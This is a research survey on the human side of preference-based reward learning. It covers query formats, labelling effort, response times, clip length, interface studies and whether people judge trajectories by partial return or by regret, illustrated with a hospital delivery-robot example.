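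In these learning experiments, a program simulated the annotators by drawing each word's score from a published sentiment dataset, with random variation, and answering accordingly. The times came from real people, 83 for selection and 63 for ranking. The totals therefore combine human speed with a program's accuracy, and don't account for any extra mistakes people make when ranking a long list.

Words also take almost no time to inspect. In the fitted model, each extra word adds only 0.63 seconds to a selection and 4.41 seconds to a ranking. If each item were a video that took 22 seconds to watch, as in Shankar's study, and the number of questions stayed the same, labelling would take 9.6 hours, selection 12.3 and ranking 5.6. Selection would go from the fastest method to the slowest, because people would have to watch four videos to give detailed information about only one. These totals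 are illustrative, since people may not remember four videos well enough to rank them, but they show that a result for words could reverse for trajectories.

### Difficulty as information

A question that is hard to answer can still be informative if the person can report that it is hard. The simplest way to allow this is an "About Equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues model its use with a threshold for the smallest difference that people notice. With the threshold they used in simulations, a person presses the button 46% of the time when two options have equal value and 38% of the time when their values differ by 1. The button sped up learning in most of their simulated tasks, partly because an "About Equal" answer is also evidence about the weights. With the button, identical options no longer maximise volume removal.

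In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose distinguishability queries. The person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference only for that pair. The system learns which trajectory is better in the easier pair, and that the two trajectories in that pair differ more in value than those in the other.

In the hospital, one pair might be Tuesday's delivery and the slower run, and the other Tuesday's delivery and a six-minute run with no close pass. The nurse says the second pair is easier to compare, and in that pair she prefers the run with no close pass. Her preference alone shows only that she dislikes close passes. If avoiding a close pass is worth c minutes to her, the value gaps are |c − 3| in the first pair and c in the second, so her judgement that the second pair is easier implies that c is more than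 1.5.

That inference requires ease to depend only on the value gap, which is doubtful here. For a nurse who considers a close pass as bad as a one-minute delay, the value gap is larger in the first pair, but she may find the second pair easier because one of its runs is safer and just as fast. The engineer would then overestimate how much she cares about safety. "Easier to tell apart" is also ambiguous when two runs look very different but are about equally good.

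Feng and colleagues expect the format to reduce mental effort, and the lay summary of *Comparing Comparisons* describes the questions as easier to answer. The person avoids deliberating over the harder pair, but she has to inspect up to four trajectories instead of two and make an additional judgement, so the total effort could rise when the videos are long.

People can find it hard to judge difficulty. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators said which of two images was harder to label. They struggled more often when both images were hard to recognise, and the algorithm asked about more of these pairs in the second half of its runs. A system that looks for informative distinguishability queries could also ask harder ones over time, since the easy pairs may soon provide no new information.

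Response times let researchers gauge how difficult a question was without asking another. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can often recover response times from time stamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to study them. The link between time and preference is usually explained with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value between the options, while random noise pushes it in both directions. She answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. If the boundaries are +½ and −½, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

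Because the noise averages out, the average end point of the evidence equals the value gap multiplied by the average time. Dividing the average end point by the average time therefore recovers the gap.

| Value gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |

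Choices distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 far better than response times do. Between gaps of 5 and 10, choices hardly change, but the response time halves. In this model, response times add the most information on easy questions, where another choice alone would add very little.

Response times can also help when an engineer pools answers from many people, the problem that *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses. If 73% of staff choose the slower run, they may all mildly prefer it, with a gap of 1, or about three quarters may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly prefer the faster one. The choices look the same in both cases, but if the strong preferences had gaps of 5, the average answer would take less than half as long in the second.

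The evidence linking response time to strength of preference comes largely from psychology, and *ResponseRank* (2025) acknowledges that the relationship is complex. With video, response times also include the time spent watching, and a quick, careless click can look like a strong preference. The estimation method in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* also works with models of decision time other than drift-diffusion, but it can't show whether a particular person was paying attention.

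### Assumed and measured costs

To weigh information against effort, a system needs an estimate of the effort each kind of question takes. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) assigns 1 unit to a pairwise comparison and 1.15 to an indifference adjustment, which asks how much one objective would have to change to make two options equally good. The nurse might say that the slower run could take one more minute before it was no better than Tuesday's delivery. From that answer, the engineer learns that avoiding a close pass is worth four extra minutes to her, whereas a preference for the slower run shows only that avoiding one is probably worth more than three.

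Burnat's ratio of 1.15 comes from an experiment by Haidinger and colleagues in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. The system picks an adjustment when it offers at least 15% more information than a comparison. When Burnat raised the ratio from 1 to 3 in a sensitivity test on one benchmark, adjustments fell from 23% to 10% of preference questions.

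Other parts of the model have less support. All the decision-makers were simulated, and their adjustments were assumed to be 20% noisier than their comparisons. Burnat also tried a fatigue rule in which each adjustment makes the next one take more effort. At the highest fatigue setting, the system asked 70 preference questions instead of 159. This shows how the algorithm responds to rising effort, but real people could tire at quite a different rate.

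Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, describe Active-MoSH, a system in which a person looks at several options and adjusts a target or a strict limit on one objective, such as the radiation dose to an organ. They first assumed that choosing from a pair takes 1 unit of effort, adjusting a bound takes 2, and ranking takes 1 for each option displayed. To measure the effort, they then timed 21 crowd workers who were choosing magazine cover images and asked them to rate the mental effort of each format on a five-point scale.

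| Format | Assumed cost | Average seconds per answer | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 2.8 | 2.75 |
| Adjusting a bound | 2 | 9.7 | 3.75 |
| Ranking all options | 1 per option | 11.5 | 2.25 |
| Ranking some options | 1 per option | 16.7 | 3.00 |

Adjusting a bound took 3.5 times as long as comparing a pair, not twice as long. Ranking only some of the options took longer than ranking all of them, probably because people first had to decide which ones to rank. When Chen and colleagues repeated their simulations with effort estimates based on these times, the full version of their system still performed best.

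Slower question formats did not always feel more demanding. Full rankings took four times as long as comparing pairs but felt the least demanding. Adjusting a bound felt the most demanding, although it was faster than either kind of ranking. The workers rated each method after using it for a whole task, so their ratings may reflect how many answers it needed. A system that minimises answering time could still choose the questions that people find most demanding.

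The least demanding format is not always the best choice. In a case study with three past cervical cancer patients, one specialist had 30 minutes to plan each patient's radiotherapy. Plans made by adjusting bounds scored 1.11 on average, where 1 matches the clinically approved plan, and plans made from pairwise comparisons scored 0.80. One specialist's results are weak evidence about other users, but an expert may reasonably accept the harder task of adjusting bounds for a gain like this.

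### Whether "easy" questions are easy for people

Most of these methods treat a question as easy if the options differ enough in value. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), the speed of the drift depends only on the reward difference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks pairs of chatbot answers by the difference between their scores and labels the pairs with the largest differences "easy" and those with the smallest "difficult". A language model assigned the scores, so the measure doesn't include how difficult people find the comparisons.

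The value gap is probably a reasonable guide to difficulty when two options are nearly identical or one is clearly bad, but it is less convincing for trade-offs. Scored by information gain, a choice between five deliveries with five close passes and five slower deliveries with none is almost decisive, while a choice between one delivery of each kind is close to a coin flip. But both questions involve the same trade-off, three minutes saved per close pass, and the larger one takes five times as long to watch. If difficulty depends on the value gap relative to how different the options are, the two questions are equally hard, and the larger one would not provide the extra information that the model predicts.

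Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that a larger difference always helps. They represent options and the person's ideal as points in a space, and assume that people find it hard to compare two nearly identical options or two entirely dissimilar ones. If d is an option's squared distance from the ideal, the probability of choosing A over B is

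$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = \frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ at 0.5, a person picks the better option 81% of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 4, but only 59% of the time when they are 10 and 13, although the gap is 3 in both cases. Information gain under this model leads to pairs that are moderately far apart. The idea is plausible, but Nadagouda and colleagues test how well the system learns, using synthetic data, one user's choices between text summaries and a simulated robot. They do not test whether people find the chosen questions easier.

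Bıyık and colleagues' interpretability cost also considers more than the value gap. It makes a question cheaper when the options differ mainly in one feature:

$$\text{cost} = \varepsilon - (\text{largest feature difference}) + (\text{second-largest feature difference})$$

Here ε is a constant, and the differences are absolute values on a standardised scale. Suppose three minutes and one close pass each count as one standard unit. Tuesday's delivery and the slower run differ by one unit in both features, so the effort required to compare them is ε. Tuesday's delivery and a six-minute run with no close pass differ only in safety, by one unit, so the effort required is ε − 1.

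The question with the lower effort score is probably easier for the nurse, but with the same two candidate weights as before it yields only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.16 for the other question. Almost everyone prefers the safer run when both take the same time, so the answer reveals little about how many minutes safety is worth. The system would still ask this less useful question, because its effort score is one unit lower and that outweighs the lost information. Giving effort less weight could correct this, but the right weight depends on how much easier the question is for people.

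Bıyık and colleagues tested this effort penalty only on simulated users, whose answers depended only on the difference in value between the options. The number of features that differed had no separate effect on these users, so the simulations could not show whether the penalty makes questions easier. An engineer could test this by asking people to rate how hard it is to compare pairs that have the same difference in value but differ in either one feature or several.

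## User studies with pairs of robot and game trajectories

Many later user studies follow the format of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught programs to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair.

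### Clip length and judging time

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the program more per clip but less per frame. The time people took to judge longer clips rose roughly in line with the clips' length, but they needed a while to understand the situation even when a clip was short.

Together, these two patterns favour clips of medium length. Suppose hospital staff need two seconds to work out what is happening in a pair of clips, plus one second for each second of video. Suppose also that a clip's usefulness grows with the square root of its length, an invented rule that fits the first pattern.

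| Clip length | Time to answer | Usefulness per clip | Usefulness per second of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 1 second | 3 seconds | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.83 | 0.28 |

Very short clips waste the time people spend understanding the situation, and in long clips each extra second adds less information. Under these assumptions, the best clip takes as long to watch as the situation takes to understand. If the staff needed 20 seconds to make sense of a busy courtyard, the best clip would last 20 seconds. Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule and tried to pick the shortest clips for which judging time increased linearly with clip length.

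Clips can also be too short to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, the program never got past the first level when it learned from people, and Christiano and colleagues suspect the short clips were confusing. Earlier researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano's experiments needed about 100 times as many comparisons as that work but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The tasks in Christiano's experiments were also much harder, so the totals don't show which format is more efficient.

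Christiano and colleagues describe how judging time relates to clip length but don't give times for each length. There is little later evidence on clip length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests segments from 1 to 20 steps long. Longer segments improved learning in some conditions and made no difference in others. A program supplied all the answers, so these tests don't measure how long people take to judge.

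Some researchers have tried to save time by having people judge many behaviours at once. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) let people label whole regions of a map of the situations a robot can be in. For the same labelling time, the resulting robots performed much better on some simple simulated tasks. But a person who prefers a group of five to a group of four might not make all 20 pairwise choices the same way. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the idea to videos, sorting them into a tree of similar behaviours so that people can choose which branches to compare. Its 69% improvement in robot performance was measured with simulated users.

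### What labellers find difficult

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) began by asking people what made comparisons hard. Twelve people compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. They then watched recordings of their own screens and explained what they had been thinking.

Participants first had difficulty deciding what to care about. One thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably could not pick the can up again. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot push a can down and still grab it. Others could not tell whether a path was long, because they did not know how long paths usually were. Participants may therefore weigh criteria differently in their early answers than in their later ones.

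People also missed details. One participant overlooked a small collision between the can and the table, and nobody could see how hard the gripper was pressing. Boredom was the third difficulty. Sessions averaged only about 15 minutes, but one participant called the task "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS, a labelling system, to help with all three. It starts with pairs of very different runs, so that people soon see the range of behaviour. Buttons let people jump to important moments, such as collisions and the point where the robot lets go of the can. A chart shows where each run differs most from the rest. Every ten pairs or so, the system repeats an earlier pair. It then displays praise for careful work if the person gives the same answer, or a suggestion to rest if the answer has changed.

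### Testing the improved interface

Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to FARPLS or to a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person compared 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental challenge, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
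| Confidence in own answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| "I can easily establish comparison criteria", from 1 to 7 | 4.67 | 5.62 |

The differences in consistency, time and ease of forming criteria were statistically significant, but those in mental challenge and confidence were not. Mental load was measured with a single question to 21 people per group, which could easily miss a modest difference.

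As a rough calculation, suppose people have a fixed preference in every pair and slip at random. Then 79% agreement implies that about 12% of their answers are slips, and 89% implies about 6%. An answer carries at most 0.47 bits of information at a 12% error rate and 0.68 bits at 6%. FARPLS therefore gives about 44% more information per answer but takes 39% more time, so the two interfaces give almost the same amount of information per minute. FARPLS would still be worthwhile where errors do lasting damage, as in Shao's binary search, or where the supply of pairs is limited.

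Even that calculation may make FARPLS look better than it is. The chart gave people the same cue each time a pair came up, so they could answer consistently by following it without watching the robot closely. Lyu and colleagues did not have enough data to train a reward function and see whether the more consistent answers produced better behaviour. They also tested all the features together, so the study can't show whether the buttons, charts, messages or order of the pairs made the difference.

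In interviews, 18 of the 21 people in the plain group said they had overlooked power use, 14 contact force and 8 the orientation of the can, but nobody had missed collisions altogether. Lyu and colleagues conclude that these people were overconfident, since they were about as confident as the FARPLS group. This conclusion is plausible for the can's orientation, which is visible. It is less fair for contact force, which the videos do not show, and for power use, since ignoring it is not a mistake for someone who doesn't care how much electricity the robot uses.

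The times are also weak evidence that longer clips take longer to compare. The runs lasted up to eight seconds, and people using the plain interface took about 12 seconds per pair, compared with three to five seconds for Christiano's clips of one or two seconds. But White's participants took about seven seconds to compare clips as short as Christiano's, so tasks and instructions also affect the time. Practice does too. The 12 people in Lyu's first study averaged 26 seconds per pair with a similar plain interface, and in the larger study the time per pair fell as the session went on.

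### Questions that make sense to people

*CRED* offers some evidence on whether questions that are informative in theory are also easy for people, which the last section left open. It draws several candidate sets of weights and plans the best run for each. In the hospital, one run might be ideal for a nurse in a hurry and another for a cautious one. It then shows the person the most informative pair. It can also change the surroundings, for instance by replacing a paved path with grass, to reveal a difference that the original map would hide.

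The researchers asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with this method and with each of two alternatives. One alternative used random runs in random surroundings, and the other used the system's current best guess with some random deviations. In one task a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid electronics; in the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Participants saw the runs as arrows drawn on a picture, so they had very little to watch. The results are medians:

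| Measure | CRED | Random runs | Best guess with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the assigned reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with the assigned reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose", from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED did best on every measure, although its lead over random runs in the coffee task was not statistically significant. Random runs led to more accurate rewards than the other alternative, the best-guess method, but people found the random runs harder to compare and more demanding.

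In simulations of the delivery task, random runs in random surroundings did about as well as CRED. These runs did not have to reach the goal, so they were more varied and therefore more informative to a simulated user, who perceives every feature perfectly. People found them harder to interpret, and in the user study their answers about these runs produced a clearly less accurate reward than CRED did. The simulations used more questions, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that questions that confuse people can still score well in tests with simulated users.

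In the delivery task, the researchers told people to avoid asphalt and mentioned that grass might use more energy. The reward used to score their answers gave asphalt a weight of −5, grass −2 and path length −1. Nobody could have worked out those ratios from the instructions, so part of the gap between the accuracy of 0.78 and a perfect score may reflect reasonable readings of a vague goal.

### Telling people what to look at

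Merker and colleagues start with a robot that has already learned something from demonstrations. A person teaching it to carry a mug might keep the mug upright but pay little attention to a laptop. The system can discard what it seemed to learn about the laptop, so that its questions focus on the laptop. It can also tell the person that what it learned about the laptop is uncertain and ask her to concentrate on that when she answers.

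Twelve people tried all four combinations of these two changes, answering ten questions per combination in each of two tasks, or 80 questions each. Both changes made the learned reward more accurate, and using both helped more than using either alone. The explanations, which told people where to look, also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), made their purpose clearer (p = 0.03) and reduced workload (p = 0.002). The better choice of questions had no detectable effect on workload.

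The explanation works partly by changing the question. If the engineer tells a nurse to concentrate on close passes, she has less to inspect and can choose the slower delivery over Tuesday's without considering whether three minutes matter. But the engineer then learns only that she dislikes close passes, not how many minutes she would give up to avoid one.

In Merker's simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse because the answers held no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The rewards learned from participants were still better with explanations after ten questions, possibly because people still consider other features when asked to ignore them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another said they liked balancing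 the features without help. Participants did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher overall, nor did they feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn.

In the user study, the system always named the feature that the earlier teaching had neglected, because the researchers supplied the right answer. A deployed system would have to identify that feature itself and could direct people's attention to the wrong one.

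In Merker's study, overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparing runs and 24.2 for correcting the robot by physically moving it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17.4 comes only from rounds with explanations. Explanations reduced workload, so the average for comparing runs without them would probably have been closer to 24.2.

### Asking for more than a choice

An explanation gives information to the person. Several other methods ask the person to give more to the system.

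In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, people chose between two driving trajectories and then named the feature most responsible for their preference. The paper's model is that people tend to name the feature with the largest contribution, which is its weight multiplied by the difference between the runs. If a nurse gives each minute a weight of −1 and each close pass −4, and Tuesday's delivery differs from the slower run by three minutes and one close pass, the contributions are 3 for time and 4 for safety. At the same noise level as before, she would name safety 73% of the time.

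This is also the probability that she chooses the slower run, because when only two features differ and each favors a different run, the feature that matters more to her decides the choice. Her reason then tells the engineer nothing beyond her choice, unless she made a mistake in one of the two answers. The model treats the answers as independent, so the engineer would count the same evidence twice.

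The extra question is much more useful when one run is better in every way. Suppose the nurse compares a six-minute delivery with no close passes and a nine-minute delivery with one. With the two earlier candidate weights for a close pass, −2 and −4, her choice yields only about 0.002 bits, because almost anyone would choose the first delivery. Asking which feature mattered more yields 0.16 bits, as much as the difficult comparison between Tuesday's delivery and the slower run. But to answer it, she has to weigh three minutes against a close pass, which she didn't have to do to choose between the deliveries.

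Ten people with driving experience answered 20 questions that included a feature question and 20 that did not. They then compared the driving that the system had learned from each set and chose the version learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also said that naming features improved their comparisons, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7. In a small pilot, the estimated chance of choosing the better of two runs that differed in value by 1 was 83% without feature questions and over 99% when a feature question followed the choice.

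The researchers suggest that the pairs may have been easier to compare because their system picked ones that differed in only a few features, to make the feature answers useful. Naming a reason may also make people look more carefully. The main study gave each method the same number of questions, so the version with feature questions collected up to twice as many answers, and the study can't show which method would do better given equal time.

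The researchers also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. In simulations, this option improved learning, but learning became much worse when the system also took such answers into account in choosing its questions. In the one case reported, the system gave the true weights a probability of 1.2% without the option, 1.6% with it, and 0.3% when its choice of questions also accounted for such answers.

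In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), a person compared 350 pairs of runs by an off-road robot, choosing the better run and ticking any reasons that applied, such as a shorter path or safe clearance from obstacles. The researchers trained a program to predict both the choices and the reasons. The robot's final reward combined a standard task reward with the one learned from people, at two strengths. Three annotators then judged the resulting behaviour without knowing how each version had been trained.

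| What the program learned from | Preferred by annotators, weaker human reward | Preferred by annotators, stronger human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on erratic rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a lot. However, a penalty on rewards that were very large or changed sharply from one step to the next did at least as well, and adding reasons to the penalty did not further improve these ratings. The penalty requires no effort from people. Reasons did have some benefits elsewhere, since the robot with both reasons and the penalty kept the greatest distance from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues did not measure how much longer people took to tick the reasons.

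*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) also lets a person mark the steps that mattered in each clip. The program calculates which steps its predicted reward is most sensitive to, and training makes these match the marked steps more closely. In tests with three simulated walking robots, the marks sped up learning on average, but with error-free answers the improvement was conclusive for only one robot, a one-legged hopper. With enough training, the robots reached the same performance without the marks.

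No people took part. A program produced the marks by analysing a robot that had already learned the task, so the marks may be far more precise than a person's. Each clip could be up to 50 steps long, so a question could involve up to 100 steps. Karalus accepts that the marking takes more mental effort but argues that people may need to answer fewer questions. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how long the marking takes, which a simulation can't measure.

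People can also comment on a robot's behavior instead of comparing trajectories. Shankar and colleagues showed participants the kitchen task in stages and asked for comments, which a language model turned into rules for the robot. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. The session took a little over six minutes, two minutes longer than the questionnaire about the same preferences, but participants rated it as less mentally demanding. It also scored better than the video comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX. The method does require the language model to infer whether "too fast" applies everywhere or only near the wheelchair.

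### Fatigue, long trajectories and expert judges

These studies are better for comparing formats than for learning how hours of the work affect people. *CRED* limited the number of methods it tested to avoid tiring participants. Shankar and colleagues stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes for the same reason, and they measured workload but not errors. Christiano's experiments used up to five hours of human time, but the results describe what the programs learned and don't show whether people's answers got worse over time.

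Lyu's repeated pairs were spread across the session, but with only 21 people in each group, they can't reliably show whether fatigue made answers less consistent. A consistency rate of 80% on any one repeat would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a ten-point drop between the start and end of the session could go undetected. The falling time per pair doesn't settle the question, since it could reflect practice or carelessness.

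The longest videos in Lyu's study lasted eight seconds, while the delivery robot's runs last six minutes or more. If judging time kept growing in line with length, people would need at least nine minutes to compare two nine-minute deliveries side by side. They would probably skip ahead, and what they skipped would affect their answers. Buttons that jump to important moments could help, but someone has to decide in advance which moments are important. Lyu's system, for example, has buttons for collisions but would have none for moments involving a visitor on crutches.

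Experts may judge trajectories more quickly or accurately than novices, and they may also use different criteria. Several of Lyu's participants, most of whom knew little about robotics, said they would ignore specialist measures such as the angle of the arm, which an engineer worried about wear might put first. In Christiano's experiments, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues made those comparisons themselves, knowing exactly how the program would use each answer.

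## Experiments on what people count when they judge a trajectory

Suppose a nurse watches two clips of the delivery robot and says she prefers the second. To learn from her answer, the engineer has to make an assumption about how she compared them. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assume that people add up the reward inside each clip, which is called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far the robot's actions fell short of the best it could have done.

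### Partial return and regret

The two rules can give opposite answers even on a small grid. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each move, earns 50 for reaching the ward, and earns 2 for collecting an empty meal tray. The robot starts six squares from the ward, and the tray is three squares away in the opposite direction. In one clip the robot makes three moves towards the ward, and in the other it makes three moves to the tray.

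If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the best score the robot could still get from a given position.

| | Towards the ward | To the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Best score available at the start | 44 | 44 |
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
| Best score still available at the end | 47 | 41 |
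| Regret | 0 | 4 |

With partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of people should prefer the tray clip. With regret, 98% should prefer the ward clip.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the first car hasn't hit the wall yet.

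The rules disagree because a clip can end before the consequences of the robot's actions appear. If two complete deliveries start in the same place and nothing happens by chance, partial return and regret always favour the same one. Short clips take less time to watch, but a person who judges them by regret has to imagine what the robot could have done instead and what it can still do. She also has to know what the best action was, so a nurse who doesn't know the lift is broken will count a necessary detour as a mistake.

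### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online to judge how a delivery van moved around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 for each move on plain road and 2 for each move on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers taught people these values as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers discarded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

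Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, and a rule that weighted the three parts of regret separately did better still. The last column below shows roughly the probability each rule gave to a typical answer, calculated from the rule's average error.

| Rule | Average error (log loss) | Probability of a typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
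| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret's three parts, weighted freely | 0.548 | 58% |

All of these probabilities are low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. The gaps are small, but there is stronger evidence that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (p < 0.0001).

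The freely weighted rule also shows where people depart from regret. With the weight on the reward inside the clip set to 1, the van's prospects at the end had a weight of 0.94 and its prospects at the start had a weight of −0.53. Under regret, these weights would be 1 and −1. People therefore counted where the van ended up almost as much as regret does, but counted where it started only about half as much.

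This gives the van credit for a good starting position. Suppose two clips each show three perfect moves on plain road, but one starts ten squares nearer the destination. The clips have equal partial return and equal regret, but the fitted weights give the one that starts nearer about an 80% chance of being preferred. An engineer can avoid this problem by comparing clips that start in the same place.

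The filtering limits how far these results generalise, because the recruits who remained, only about a third, probably understood the task better than a typical viewer would. Viewers who can't tell a good move from a bad one have little choice but to judge what they see.

### The effect on learned rewards

Knox and colleagues then used the answers to learn reward functions. Both rules always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but with 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule did so more often.

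Partial return did this well only after the researchers added pairs in which one clip ended early. With only the first 1,437 answers, it produced a van that scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. Regret scored 0.999 with the same answers. In those pairs, both clips contained the same number of moves before any ending, so adding 2 points to the reward for every move would have raised both totals equally. The answers therefore fitted a reward of +1 per move just as well as a reward of −1, and a reward of +1 per move gives the van no reason to arrive.

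The hospital engineer would face the same problem with two-second clips. Under partial return, comparing clips of equal length can't show whether an extra minute is good or bad. So part of regret's advantage comes from how much one can learn from the pairs under each rule, not from how people judge.

The regret assumption has drawbacks too. In simulations where the engineer assumed the wrong rule, fitting regret to answers based on partial return led to worse results than fitting partial return to answers based on regret. Regret also takes more computing, because the engineer has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function the system considers.

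### Teaching people to follow a rule

An engineer can try to get people to answer the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this, mostly with the same delivery van.

They first displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the numbers. This would rarely be possible in practice, since an engineer who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function. They then trained people to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". People practised on sample pairs with feedback, then judged 50 new pairs without help. Finally, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the others saw "Which path has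 better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule.

| Method | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
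| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

When no one tried to influence people, their answers matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments, which supports Knox's earlier result. This also left more room to move people towards partial return than towards regret.

Changing a few words raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points without extra effort from the people answering. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect, even in a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In that version, agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

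The groups were small, with about 40 people in each group that saw the displayed numbers or served as a control for them, and only nine or ten per group in the other experiments. The statistical tests also treat several hundred answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The influenced answers usually produced better reward functions too. Training in partial return on the same task was the exception, and made the learned rewards worse. The researchers had chosen the clips at random, and too few pairs had one clip that reached the destination early. Performance improved after they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers.

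### Why the training did not transfer

An engineer usually can't train people on the task she wants to learn about, because she doesn't yet know its reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the van task and tested them on another, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The spaceship task had different rewards, including a penalty of 5 for an ordinary move and 15 for crossing an asteroid field.

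People trained in partial return applied it to the spaceship, but training in regret made no difference. The researchers suspect that mental load explains the difference. People can use partial return by adding up what they see, but to use regret as taught, they had to work out the best route from the end of each clip in a world they had only just learned about.

A survey after the task supports this explanation. Ten people in each group answered on scales from 1 to 7.

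| Question | Trained in partial return | Trained in regret |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at working out the score you were taught? | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| How often did you agree with the rule? | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People agreed more with regret but found it harder to use. When training and testing used the same task, the two groups did not differ significantly in focus or in confidence at working out the score.

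But even the regret group's 2.4 is on the easy side of the scale, and the survey didn't measure mental load with an established questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX. Training also had little room to improve people's judgements, because untrained people already matched regret 72.9% of the time with the spaceship, and no group in any of the experiments got above 76%. Training may have replaced a quick judgement with a laborious calculation that was no more accurate. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, but they haven't tested this.

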